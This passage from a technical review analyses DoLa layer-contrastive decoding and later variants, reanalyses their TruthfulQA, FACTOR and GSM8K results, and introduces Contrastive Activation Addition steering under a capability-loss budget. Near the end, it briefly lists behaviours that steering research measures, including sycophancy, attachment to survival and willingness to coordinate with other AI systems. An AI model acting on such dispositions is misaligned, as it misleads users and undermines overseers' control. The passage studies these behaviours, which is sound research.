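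At every new token, DoLa reads a prediction from each candidate layer and picks the layer whose prediction differs most from the final one. The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares two distributions $p$ and $q$ with their average $m$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p \,\|\, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

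It is zero when the two predictions agree and grows as they put their probability on different tokens. Chuang and colleagues wanted a layer after which the model still changes its prediction a lot, because they expected such a change to bring in factual knowledge. (The Hugging Face code computes both KL terms in the opposite direction, from the average to each prediction, so it may sometimes pick a different layer.)

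If $q_N$ is the final layer's prediction and $q_M$ the prediction from the chosen early layer, the score of a token $x$ is

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} \log \dfrac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)} & \text{if } q_N(x) \ge \tau \max_w q_N(w) \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The condition on the first line is the plausibility threshold, which keeps a token only if the final layer gives it at least a fraction τ of the top token's probability. Chuang and colleagues set this fraction to 0.1 (they write it α, but it is unrelated to steering strength). A softmax then turns the scores back into probabilities. Both the log-ratio and the threshold come from *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), which compares a large model with a smaller one.

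Suppose three tokens have these probabilities, and no other token reaches 0.04 in the final layer:

| Token | Final layer | Early layer | Ratio | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.33 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.05 | 7 | 1.95 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 | 3.00 |

Ordinary greedy decoding would choose A. The threshold is 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04, which removes C, and B then wins with 84% of the probability after the softmax. Without the threshold, C would win, even though the final layer gives it only a 2% chance. Contrasting tiny probabilities is risky because a token can go from 0.001 to 0.02 without becoming a sensible answer.

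The threshold also prevents DoLa from changing the model's choice when the final layer strongly favors one token. If that token has a probability of 0.95, no other token can reach the threshold of 0.095, so DoLa has to keep it, however little its probability grew between layers. The same holds whenever the top token's probability is above about 0.91.

This calculation does not test whether an answer is true. If A is "Seattle" and B is "Olympia", DoLa has corrected an error, but if the names are swapped, it has replaced a right answer with a wrong one. As Huang notes, a token's rise through the layers can reflect a fact, an instruction taking effect or a mistake the model is growing more confident in.

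### The case for late-arriving facts

Chuang and colleagues hypothesised that factual knowledge emerges mainly in the later layers. Earlier layers would then favour words that merely fit the sentence, and subtracting their predictions would make the factual knowledge stand out. They based this partly on earlier research into where models store facts and partly on their own observations of LLaMA-7B. When the model named Wole Soyinka as the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, in 1986, its predictions for the name and the year kept changing up to the highest layers. Its predictions for words such as "was" and "the", and for phrases repeated from the question, settled around the middle layers.

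They then examined about 3,250 examples from CoNLL-2003, a collection of text with the names marked. For each token, they recorded which even-numbered layer differed most from the final one. That layer was in the upper half of the model for 59% of the tokens in names but only 22% of other tokens.

So names tend to settle later than ordinary words. But DoLa works only if true names gain more probability than false ones such as "Seattle", and this experiment didn't compare the two. Da Silva and colleagues later found that correct and incorrect answers begin to gain probability at the same layer, and *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) disputes that the middle layers hold a usable factual contrast. Words that don't depend on factual knowledge can also settle late. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, GPT-2 only had to repeat the word "plasma" from earlier in the text, yet it didn't settle on the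 word until the very last layers.

Some of Chuang and colleagues' control experiments also fit poorly with their claim that the method requires an early layer with plausible but less factual information. Contrasting with layer 0 alone raised LLaMA-7B's MC1 on TruthfulQA from 25.6% to 31.6%, almost as far as the full method's 32.2%. Layer 0 holds only the embedding of the latest token and has no information about the question. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on subtracting a partly formed answer.

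Choosing the layer separately for each token wasn't essential on TruthfulQA either. Always using layer 30 gave LLaMA-7B an MC1 of 34.5%, better than the dynamic choice. In *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) found that DoLa mostly picks the shallowest layers in its range. Here those are the layers near 16, at the opposite end of the range from the best fixed choice.

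On FACTOR, even a randomly chosen layer raised LLaMA-7B's score from 58.3% to 60.0% on news and from 58.6% to 59.6% on Wikipedia. Random selection was worse than no intervention only for the larger models, although Chuang and colleagues conclude from this experiment that it is worse in general. The better argument for choosing the layer dynamically is that it needs less tuning. The best fixed layer was 10 in one sample of GSM8K problems and 2 in another, and layer 10 did worse on the second sample.

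### What LLaMA gained

Chuang and colleagues tested four sizes of the original LLaMA. Besides TruthfulQA, FACTOR and GSM8K they used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Each cell gives the plain model's score and then DoLa's, in percent:

| Model | TruthfulQA MC1 | TruthfulQA MC2 | FACTOR news | FACTOR Wikipedia | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
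|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 58.3 → 62.0 | 58.6 → 62.2 | 60.1 → 64.1 | 10.8 → 10.5 |
| 13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 61.1 → 62.5 | 62.6 → 66.2 | 66.6 → 67.6 | 16.7 → 18.0 |
| 33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 63.8 → 65.4 | 69.5 → 70.3 | 69.9 → 72.1 | 33.8 → 35.5 |
| 65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 46.9 → 64.6 | 63.6 → 66.2 | 72.2 → 72.4 | 70.5 → 72.9 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

The MC2 scores are the least trustworthy, although they look the most impressive, because Chuang and colleagues left out the final softmax when scoring these answers. Da Silva and colleagues later criticised this omission. With the softmax, LLaMA-7B's MC2 is 52.2%. Its MC1 hardly changes, at 31.9%, which is still an improvement of about 6 points. On the three larger models, MC1 changed by little more than a point in either direction.

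Scores on FACTOR and StrategyQA improved at every model size. The gains on FACTOR ranged from 0.2 to 3.7 points, with the 7B model gaining the most or close to it on both parts. StrategyQA scores rose by 4 points for the 7B model and by 1 to 2.4 points for the others. These results are encouraging for small models, because StrategyQA requires the model to write out its reasoning, and scores would probably fall if the method badly disrupted text generation.

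The exception is GSM8K, where the larger models gained between 1.3 and 2.8 points but LLaMA-7B slipped from 10.8% to 10.5%. The test has 1,319 problems, so this is a difference of about four, far too few to establish harm. But it isn't evidence that arithmetic was preserved either, because the plain model solved so few problems. MPT-7B, the only other 7B model in the study, also fell on GSM8K, from 8.3% to 8.0%, although its joint score on TruthfulQA rose from 26.6% to 46.0%. These results give no reason to expect DoLa to help a 7B model with mathematics.

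Contrasting with a separate model was clearly worse for arithmetic. LLaMA-7B's GSM8K score fell to between 5.0% and 9.0% with six reference models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. Chuang and colleagues suspect that a separate model has some reasoning ability, which the subtraction removes, whereas LLaMA-7B's own lower layers have none.

GPT-4 also graded longer answers to 80 open questions and generally rated DoLa's higher, but the printed examples show that these grades are weak evidence of accuracy. Asked how many atoms there are in a grain of salt, LLaMA-33B with DoLa wrote that each molecule of salt has two sodium atoms, then gave two different totals, 1.77 × 10²⁶ and 7.025 × 10²⁵. The actual number is around 10¹⁸. GPT-4 praised the answer's accuracy and gave it 8 out of 10, while the plain model's answer, which was shorter and also wrong, got 4.

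DoLa adds little computing time because the model still runs only once per token, and the extra work is reading predictions from the candidate layers. Time per token rose by 6% for the 7B model and by 1% to 8% for the larger ones. LLaMA-7B's peak memory grew by about 150 megabytes. The overhead may be larger on newer models. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), working mainly with the Llama 3 family in *PruneCD*, measured a drop from 35.8 to 30.8 tokens per second. Llama 3's vocabulary is about four times as large as LLaMA's, so each readout takes more computation.

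### More answers from LLaMA-33B, and more false ones

When the models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA, the joint score rose by 12 to 17 points, and this is the improvement that Chuang and colleagues put in their abstract. The parts behind it differ a good deal between sizes:

| Model | Truthful (%) | Informative (%) | Both (%) | "I have no comment" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.4 → 42.1 | 96.3 → 98.3 | 26.9 → 40.8 | 2.9 → 0.6 |
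| 13B | 38.8 → 48.8 | 93.6 → 94.9 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 6.7 → 2.1 |
| 33B | 62.5 → 56.4 | 69.0 → 92.4 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 38.1 → 8.2 |
| 65B | 50.2 → 54.3 | 84.5 → 94.7 | 34.8 → 49.2 | 19.1 → 4.8 |

LLaMA-7B rarely declined to answer even without DoLa, so its gain means that many more of the answers it gave were true. LLaMA-33B gained the most, 17.4 points, even though its truthfulness fell. Chuang and colleagues' figures show truthfulness rising for only three of the four model sizes, although they write that DoLa raises it consistently.

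Subtracting the joint score from the two averages shows where LLaMA-33B's answers went:

| Kind of answer | Plain (%) | DoLa (%) |
|---|---|---|
| True and informative | 31.7 | 49.1 |
| True but uninformative | 30.8 | 7.3 |
| False but informative | 37.3 | 43.3 |
| False and uninformative | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The plain model avoided many questions by giving uninformative answers. With DoLa it attempted most of them, and the number of true, informative answers rose by far more than the number of false ones. DoLa mainly improved coverage, though it may also have improved accuracy, because the true share of the informative answers rose from 46% to 53%. The averages can't show whether DoLa corrected old errors or whether the model already knew the answers to the questions it had been avoiding.

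DoLa gave about 50 more false answers than the plain model over the 817 questions. Whether it is still the better choice depends on how harmful a false answer is. If a true, informative answer earns one point and an uninformative one earns none, DoLa scores higher as long as each false answer loses less than about 2.9 points. It would suit a quiz game, but probably not questions about drug doses. These figures are approximate, because the automatic judge apparently counted some of the plain model's refusals as informative.

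DoLa's repetition penalty, rather than its contrast between layers, may have reduced the refusals. The penalty, set at 1.2, lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. In the Hugging Face code, that includes tokens in the prompt, and the TruthfulQA prompt contains the phrase "I have no comment". Chuang and colleagues tested the penalty separately on StrategyQA and GSM8K, where it helped DoLa and hurt the plain model, but they did not do so on TruthfulQA. Running plain LLaMA-33B on TruthfulQA with the same penalty would show whether the penalty alone reduces refusals.

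The same pattern appears in a newer model. Yu and colleagues found that DoLa raised the informativeness of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's answers from 42.0% to 66.5% but lowered their truthfulness from 88.9% to 79.1%, so the share of false answers nearly doubled.

### GPT-2 Medium

Chuang and colleagues also tried DoLa on GPT-2 Medium, which has 335 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as LLaMA-7B. On TruthfulQA, MC1 fell from 23.5% to 22.9% and MC3 from 20.0% to 16.4%. FACTOR scores fell much more, from 41.0% to 22.2% on news and from 31.6% to 20.9% on Wikipedia.

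They conjecture that a model this small learns too few facts for its layers to differ in factual knowledge. That would explain why DoLa didn't help, but it doesn't fully explain why accuracy fell so far, to below the 25% expected from guessing among FACTOR's four continuations.

A technical problem may have contributed. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to look up input tokens and score output tokens, so reading layer 0 mostly returns the token that has just gone in. Chuang and colleagues excluded layer 0 for MPT-7B for this reason, but they don't mention doing so for GPT-2. The Hugging Face code skips layer 0 in models that share the matrix this way.

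This result comes from one 2019 model, so the effect of size can't be separated from those of depth, training data and implementation. It also leaves the range between 335 million and 7 billion parameters untested. Still, it was an early sign that DoLa might fail on very small models.

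## DoLa retested on newer and smaller models

Most of the 2023 evidence for DoLa came from one family of models. Da Silva and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice tests on ten models from seven families. Seven of the models have about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and three have about 70 billion. Among the small models, only the original LLaMA improved by more than a point on both TruthfulQA and FACTOR.

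To find a setting that would help, they tried four sets of candidate layers for each small model: the bottom half, the middle half, the top half, and all layers except the last. With the best of these, they tried six plausibility thresholds, from 0, which excludes no tokens, to 0.9, which keeps only tokens almost as probable as the most probable one. They then reported the setting with the highest MC1, apparently measured on the same questions, which if anything makes DoLa look better than it is. But they chose the layers with the threshold at 0.1, and six of the seven small models then did best on TruthfulQA at 0, where another set of layers might have worked better.

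### How the original scoring favoured long answers

Evaluators normally score a reference answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. A log-probability is never above zero, so an extra token can't raise the total. But before the softmax, DoLa's score for a token is a log-ratio, which is positive whenever the token is more probable in the final layer than in the early one. Chuang and colleagues added up these log-ratios as if they were log-probabilities, so an extra token could raise an answer's score.

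Suppose a question has a false answer of two tokens and a true answer of five, and the answers differ only in length. Every token in both has a probability of 0.5 in the final layer and 0.1 in the early layer, which is a ratio of 5. If the ratios of the competing tokens at each position add up to 3.33, the softmax gives each answer token a probability of 5 / (5 + 3.33), or 0.6.

| Scoring | False answer | True answer | MC2 (%) |
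|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.5⁵ = 0.031 | 11 |
| DoLa with softmax | 0.6² = 0.36 | 0.6⁵ = 0.078 | 18 |
| DoLa without softmax | 5² = 25 | 5⁵ = 3,125 | 99 |

Without the softmax, the true answer scores much higher because it is three tokens longer. A false answer would have the same advantage if it were the longer one. This bias toward longer answers raises TruthfulQA scores because the right answer is often the longest.

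Da Silva and colleagues confirmed the effect by leaving out the contrast between layers. They shifted the plain model's logits so that none was negative, added 20 to each and summed them without a softmax. The added constant contains no information about truth and only makes longer answers score higher. Yet LLaMA-7B's MC2 rose from 40.6% to 61.5%, close to the 61.8% they got with DoLa and the original scoring.

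### What was left after the correction

The table shows Da Silva and colleagues' results for the small models, in percent. Where there is an arrow, the plain model's score is on the left and the score for DoLa with the softmax is on the right. The next two columns show MC2 for DoLa without the softmax and for the plain model with the added constant.

| Model | MC1 | MC2 | MC2, no softmax | MC2, constant only | FACTOR news |
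|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 25.7 → 31.8 | 40.6 → 52.0 | 61.8 | 61.5 | 58.5 → 62.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 28.5 → 28.9 | 43.4 → 43.9 | 62.4 | 61.8 | 72.2 → 72.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.0 → 31.7 | 48.8 → 48.8 | 63.4 | 64.9 | 75.6 → 75.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 31.6 → 31.6 | 48.1 → 48.2 | 62.8 | 64.3 | 75.8 → 76.2 |
| OLMo 7B | 25.1 → 25.1 | 39.6 → 39.5 | 61.2 | 51.9 | 66.6 → 66.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 22.5 → 26.1 | 37.2 → 52.5 | 59.7 | 58.3 | 51.3 → 48.0 |
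| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 64.7 | 66.2 | 69.3 → 68.4 |

LLaMA-7B's MC2 still rises by 11 points, about half the 23 points that Chuang and colleagues reported. Llama 3 8B gains nothing with the softmax, though it would have appeared to gain almost 15 points with the original scoring.

Da Silva and colleagues give two MC2 scores for Qwen 2 without DoLa, 58% in their main results and 49.35% in an appendix. With the lower score as the baseline, DoLa would produce a small gain instead of a loss. The lower score is probably a copying error, because all three of the appendix's "baseline" scores for this model match, to four decimal places, its scores for DoLa with the bottom half of the layers.

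Even LLaMA-7B's gain on TruthfulQA depends on removing the plausibility threshold. At the usual value of 0.1, its MC1 was 25.5%, slightly below the plain model's score. The threshold works badly in multiple choice because one improbable word can rule out an entire reference answer. But text generation needs the threshold to keep contrastive decoding from choosing absurd tokens. The best setting for this test is therefore a poor guide to how DoLa would perform in ordinary use.

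The best layers also differed between benchmarks. For LLaMA-7B, the top half worked best on TruthfulQA but lowered FACTOR accuracy from 58.5% to 53.7%, while the bottom half raised it to 62.5%. The top half also lowered Qwen 2 7B's FACTOR accuracy, from 69.3% to 50.3%. Pythia dropped to 28.3%, close to guessing, with the bottom half and no threshold. Someone running one of these models as a general assistant would have to pick one setting without knowing which benchmark the next question resembles.

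### Why subtracting an early layer may do nothing

Da Silva and colleagues applied the logit lens to TruthfulQA answers and found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers stayed low through most of the model, then rose sharply at the same layer. An early layer that gives both answers almost no probability can't help separate them.

Probabilities that rise at the same layer can still rise by different factors, so this evidence alone doesn't rule out a useful contrast for some questions. Yu and colleagues showed the problem more clearly by measuring the entropy of the early predictions that DoLa used in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 TriviaQA prompts. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the tokens. It averaged 11.75, and the maximum for this model's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens is 11.76, so the early layer was giving nearly every token about the same probability.

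If the early prediction is exactly uniform over $V$ tokens, the log-ratio becomes

$$\log \frac{q_N(x)}{1/V} = \log q_N(x) + \log V$$

DoLa then adds the same constant to every token's score. If there is no threshold, the softmax cancels the constant and returns the plain model's probabilities. This would explain why DoLa's scores for Llama 3 8B, Mistral and OLMo were within 0.3 points of the plain model's on all three TruthfulQA measures. Without the softmax, the constant remains and each extra token adds about 11.8 to an answer's score, which again favors longer answers.

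A uniform early prediction would also leave greedy decoding unchanged, because adding the same constant to every token's score doesn't change which token scores highest. The prediction is only nearly uniform, so DoLa could still change the choice when two candidates are almost tied. If plain greedy decoding ran without the repetition penalty, the large drop in uninformative answers that Yu and colleagues saw with DoLa on this model is therefore more likely due to the penalty than to the contrast.

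Yu and colleagues generated text with the Hugging Face code, which doesn't normalise the early vectors, and this may explain part of the flatness. But sharper early predictions wouldn't necessarily separate true answers from false ones.

DoLa's choice of layer also varies little. Like Sakai and colleagues, Yu and colleagues found that DoLa tends to select the shallowest layer available. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, it consistently selected layer 16 when the candidates came from the upper half of the model and layer 0 when they came from the lower half.

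It is unclear why LLaMA-7B and Pythia behave differently from the others. LLaMA-7B was trained on about 1 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion, the least of the six small models with known figures. The rest were trained on 2 trillion or more. Da Silva and colleagues suggest that the amount of training may matter. But when they examined earlier versions of OLMo, right and wrong answers were already rising together after 100 billion tokens, fewer than Pythia's total. They also compared the models' architectures and found no pattern that explained the differences.

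### A later study with larger gains

Sakai and colleagues report much better results for DoLa on newer models. Their own contribution is a different way of choosing the early layer, based on how each layer spreads its attention over the preceding tokens. One version picks the layer whose attention differs most from the final layer's, another the layer with the most dispersed attention, and a third the layer with the most concentrated attention. They compared all three with DoLa, whose results on the smaller models were, in percent:

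| Model | TruthfulQA MC1 | FACTOR news | FACTOR Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.6 → 35.6 | 75.6 → 75.9 | 63.9 → 67.4 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 30.8 → 35.1 | 75.9 → 75.9 | 60.6 → 64.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 31.5 → 36.8 | 74.0 → 74.8 | 60.5 → 63.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.5 → 34.3 | 68.9 → 69.4 | 56.5 → 61.6 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 28.5 → 33.4 | 57.8 → 61.7 | 54.6 → 58.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27.1 → 34.3 | 67.7 → 46.5 | 52.4 → 40.4 |

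On FACTOR news, the only part of FACTOR that Da Silva and colleagues used, both studies found almost no change for Mistral and for 8B models of the Llama 3 generation. They disagree about TruthfulQA, but scoring without a softmax could explain the difference.

It is unclear whether Sakai and colleagues normalised their scores. They print DoLa's formula with the softmax, but they also say they followed the original evaluation protocol, which left it out when scoring answers. For Mistral 7B v0.1, they report an MC2 gain of 8.3 points. This matches neither of the gains da Silva and colleagues measured for the same model, which were 0.03 points with the softmax and 14.7 without it.

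Another clue is that the method of choosing the layer made almost no difference to Mistral's scores. DoLa and the three attention-based versions all scored 35.0% or 35.1% on MC1 and 56.3% or 56.4% on MC2, although one of them used the upper half of the model and the other three used the lower half. Nearly uniform early predictions would explain this agreement. But with a softmax and no threshold, such predictions should have left the MC2 scores close to the plain model's 48.0%, and the scores were 8 points higher. Missing normalisation would explain both the agreement and the gain, so it is the most likely explanation, though differences in prompts or in the threshold could also play a part. Rescoring one model with and without the softmax would show whether missing normalisation is the cause.

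Results from Yu and colleagues also cast doubt on the larger gains. In their tests, DoLa lowered the MC2 of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct from 52.1% to 51.7%, while Sakai and colleagues report a rise from 44.5% to 55.9% for Llama 3.2 3B. The comparison isn't exact, because only the Instruct model had been through chat training. DoLa also lowered MC2 by 1.5 to 2.2 points on Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 and on the 8B and 1B Llama models that Yu and colleagues tested.

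The best evidence for DoLa is the FACTOR Wikipedia column, where five of the six models gained between 2.8 and 5.1 points. With 2,994 questions, these gains are too large to be mostly chance. They are less convincing because it is not certain that the scores were normalised for length, which could affect the results here too when the four continuations have different numbers of tokens.

Layer contrast made Gemma 2 2B much worse on FACTOR. DoLa lowered its accuracy by 21 points on news and 12 on Wikipedia, and all three attention-based versions lowered it by 7 to 24 points. But its TruthfulQA MC1 score rose by 7 points, so testing on that benchmark alone would again have missed the damage. Small size can't be the whole reason, because Phi-2 is about as small and gained on both parts of FACTOR. Da Silva and colleagues noticed that the larger Gemma 2 9B is unusual under the logit lens, because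 its top token has a probability of nearly 1 even in the early layers. If the 2B model does the same, DoLa would be subtracting a sharply peaked early distribution, which could distort the ranking far more than subtracting a flat one.

The attention-based versions aren't a clear improvement on DoLa. On Phi-2, for instance, choosing the layer with the most concentrated attention raised MC2 from DoLa's 55.5% to 59.5%, but lowered MC1 from 33.4% to 29.3% and FACTOR news from 61.7% to 58.6%.

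Layer contrast has also had mixed results outside the usual architecture. In *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models*, Sun, Yong and colleagues (2025) tried DoLa on FLAN-T5, an encoder-decoder model in which one network processes the prompt and another uses the result at every layer to generate text. They measured how well the model followed instructions, not its factual accuracy. With DoLa, the smallest version's score rose from 20.4% to 22.9%, while the largest version's fell from 28.8% to 25.3%. They attribute this to unstable predictions in the middle layers. In one example, the word the instruction required ranked 852nd at layer 4, 5,585th at layer 8 and 5th at the final layer.

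### Does layer contrast help with arithmetic?

Like DoLa, two later methods contrast a model with a weaker version of itself, but they obtain the weaker prediction differently. Their papers both report better scores on GSM8K.

Yu and colleagues' method, PruneCD, runs the model a second time with a few layers skipped and subtracts that prediction from the full model's. They chose the layers by removing one at a time and picking those whose removal lowered MC1 the most on TruthfulQA validation questions. The weakened model keeps the last layers, so its prediction is informative rather than flat. Its average entropy was 2.27, compared with 1.37 for the full model. On average, 15.5 of its 25 most probable tokens were also in the full model's top 25, compared with 0.43 for DoLa's early layers.

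Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ALW* (adaptive layer-wise contrastive decoding), still subtract an early layer, but they train a separate small language model, RoBERTa-base, to choose it. For each training example, they find which layer in the lower half gives the correct answer the highest probability when subtracted. RoBERTa-base learns to predict that layer from the prompt, or to predict that no contrast is necessary. The method needs labelled answers and a fitted predictor, so it belongs at T2 in Huang's classification.

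The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent. The last two columns compare the newer method with the plain model.

| Model | Plain | DoLa | Newer method | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 13.6 | 12.9 | 20.1 (ALW) | 6.5 | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 76.5 | 73.2 | 78.8 (ALW) | 2.3 | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.2 | 78.2 | 81.4 (PruneCD) | 4.3 | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 66.0 | 66.4 | 70.6 (PruneCD) | 4.6 | 7% |
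| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 35.9 | 36.4 | 39.0 (PruneCD) | 3.2 | 9% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 54.1 (PruneCD) | 2.6 | 5% |

DoLa itself made little difference in Yu and colleagues' tests. Its effect on GSM8K ranged from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 1.0, or at most 14 of the 1,319 problems. The small gains depended partly on choosing the layers for that benchmark. With the layers that had worked best on TruthfulQA, the 3B model scored 64.7% and the 1B model 35.7%, both below their scores without DoLa.

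The improvement on StrategyQA did not carry over either. LLaMA-7B gained 4 points in the original study but lost 1.3 in Zhou and colleagues' test. The three newer models with 7 or 8 billion parameters lost 1.7 to 2.8 points across the two studies, while the 3B and 1B models gained just over one point each.

ALW's headline result, a 48% improvement for LLaMA-7B, is a relative gain from a very low baseline, and the model still fails four out of five problems. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which can already solve most of them, gained only 2.3 points.

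Zhou and colleagues also seem to have tested on a small sample. Of the 18 GSM8K scores in their main results, 15 correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 132, which is a tenth of the test set. If that was the sample size, LLaMA-7B solved eight or nine more problems with ALW, Llama 3 8B Instruct solved three more, and DoLa's apparent loss of 3.3 points on the 8B model was about four problems. All of these differences could be due to chance.

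ALW's gains in general knowledge also start from an oddly low baseline. ALW raised the MMLU score of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 38.4% to 44.2%, but the version without chat training had scored 65.4% in the earlier tests of activation transport. Chat training shouldn't remove that much knowledge, so the way Zhou and colleagues posed or scored the questions probably lowered the model's score without ALW. ALW may then have recovered some of the points lost to the test format.

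PruneCD has the stronger evidence. It improved GSM8K scores on all four models, and on the full test set a gain of 4.3 points means about 56 more problems solved. The improvement also held when Yu and colleagues used one setting for all tasks, with scores of 81.4% on the 8B model, 69.5% on the 3B and 37.9% on the 1B. It is unclear whether the plain model ran with the same repetition penalty as PruneCD. If it did, PruneCD's advantage could be overstated, because the penalty hurt plain LLaMA on GSM8K.

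Its effect on recall of ordinary facts was much smaller. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the share of exactly matching answers rose by 0.5 to 1.1 points on the three Llama models. If skipping "factual" layers mainly brought out stored knowledge, we would expect these scores to rise more than arithmetic scores, not less.

PruneCD's largest gain was on written TruthfulQA answers, where the 8B model's joint score rose from 37.3% to 79.0%. Many of the new answers begin with "I have no comment" and then explain the reason for the uncertainty, which the automatic judges can count as truthful and informative. These explanations are more useful than bare refusals, but they don't show that the model can give more correct facts.

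The settings that produced this gain also differ from those that preserved reasoning. Yu and colleagues used a contrast strength between 1.0 and 1.5 for TruthfulQA, while the test with one fixed setting used 0.2 and left TruthfulQA out. The results therefore show that arithmetic can improve with a weak contrast, but not that the same model could maintain its arithmetic performance at the strength that doubled its TruthfulQA score.

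## Contrastive Activation Addition under a limit on capability loss

The PruneCD results don't show how the strength that produced the largest factual gain affects a model's arithmetic. One way to answer such a question is to set the largest acceptable capability loss in advance, choose a strength that stays within it, and run every other test at that strength. Raj (2026) did this in *How Far Can You Steer?* for Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), a steering method from 2023, on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

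### A vector from paired answers

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, build the steering vector from questions with two possible answers, A and B, one showing the behaviour they want to control and the other its opposite. They run each question through the model twice, once with each answer's letter at the end, and record the residual stream at that letter. Because the rest of the text is identical, the difference between the two recordings should reflect which answer the model has just given. It also reflects the letter itself, but averaging the differences over many questions removes most of the letter's effect if the behaviour appears under A about as often as under B.

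With $h^+$ for the activations after the answer that shows the behaviour and $h^-$ for those after the other answer, the steering vector for layer $\ell$ is

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_{i,\ell}^{+} - h_{i,\ell}^{-}\right)$$

While the model writes, CAA adds this vector to the residual stream of that one layer at every position $t$ after the user's prompt:

$$x'_{\ell,t} = x_{\ell,t} + \alpha\, v_\ell$$

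A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative α weakens it. The average difference is the same kind of direction as ITI's mass mean shift, but CAA needs only labelled pairs, with no probes and no search for the best attention heads. CAA would probably belong at T1 by Huang's definitions, since it uses the examples only to compute an average. Panickssery and colleagues computed each vector in under five minutes on a single GPU.

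Hallucination is one of the seven behaviours studied. GPT-4 wrote the questions, 1,000 of which were used to compute the vector. Some ask whether the Marauder's Map, a magical object from the Harry Potter books, played a role in the United States entering the First World War. Others assume that it did and ask for the evidence. The made-up answer is treated as the positive one, so anyone who wants a more accurate model has to subtract the vector.

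On Llama 2 7B Chat this worked well. The table shows results for strengths of −1, 0 and +1 at layer 13, on 50 test questions for each measure:

| Measure | Subtracted | Unmodified | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the made-up answer, multiple choice | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Hallucination in written answers, rated from 0 to 10 by GPT-4 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |

The effect on written answers was much smaller than on multiple choice, but it was still an improvement. When Panickssery and colleagues instead fine-tuned the same model to pick the factual letter, the probability of the made-up answer fell to 0.32, but the rating of its written answers rose to 3.96, which is worse than the unmodified model's. Learning to choose the right letter evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will make up less in free text.

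### The 2023 check on general knowledge

Panickssery and colleagues conclude that CAA "minimally reduces capabilities". They tested this with ten questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, cutting the four options to two and recording the average probability of the right answer. They ran the test only on Llama 2 13B Chat, which is larger than the models considered here, and only at strengths of −1 and +1.

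For most of the seven vectors, the score stayed within a few points of the unmodified model's 0.63. Subtracting the hallucination vector, which is the case that matters for accuracy, caused the largest drop, to 0.57. Guessing between two options would score 0.50, so the model lost almost half of its lead over guessing. The score is an average probability, so it also falls when the model becomes less sure of answers it still gets right, and a six-point drop doesn't necessarily mean six points fewer correct answers. Even so, the result is not reassuring, and the check didn't include arithmetic or written reasoning.

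"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" also reports that larger steering strengths made the model's writing worse, according to both GPT-4 and human readers, so the experimenters restricted the range. That was sensible, but it left them to judge how much damage to allow.

### Choosing a strength under a budget

Raj replaces that judgement with a capability-loss budget, the largest drop that an intervention may cause on a set of protected benchmarks. The benchmarks are MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (choosing the ending that best continues a description of an everyday event). The budgets are 1, 3 and 5 percentage points.

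The four models are Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and older Llama 2 7B Chat, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3. The behaviours are the seven from 2023: hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal, acceptance of correction, attachment to survival, preference for immediate reward, and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. Most are unrelated to factual accuracy, so the pooled results describe the general effects of steering on a model.

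For each behaviour, Raj first chose a layer based on the behaviour alone. Raj scanned every layer at strengths of −1 and +1 to find where steering had the most effect, then tried nine layers around it with strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5, and kept the layer with the largest combined effect in the two directions. For hallucination, this was layer 13 in the three models with 32 layers and layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2.5.

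Ignoring capabilities at this stage keeps the search small, but the procedure could miss a neighbouring layer that gives nearly the same effect with less damage. In a separate experiment, Raj steered one behaviour at a time and measured the change in the other six. This side effect was largest about 42% of the way through the model, averaging 3.6 points of probability, compared with 0.6 to 1.6 points at the other depths tested. Layer 13 of a 32-layer model is at that depth, so the most effective layer for reducing hallucination may also be one of the least selective.

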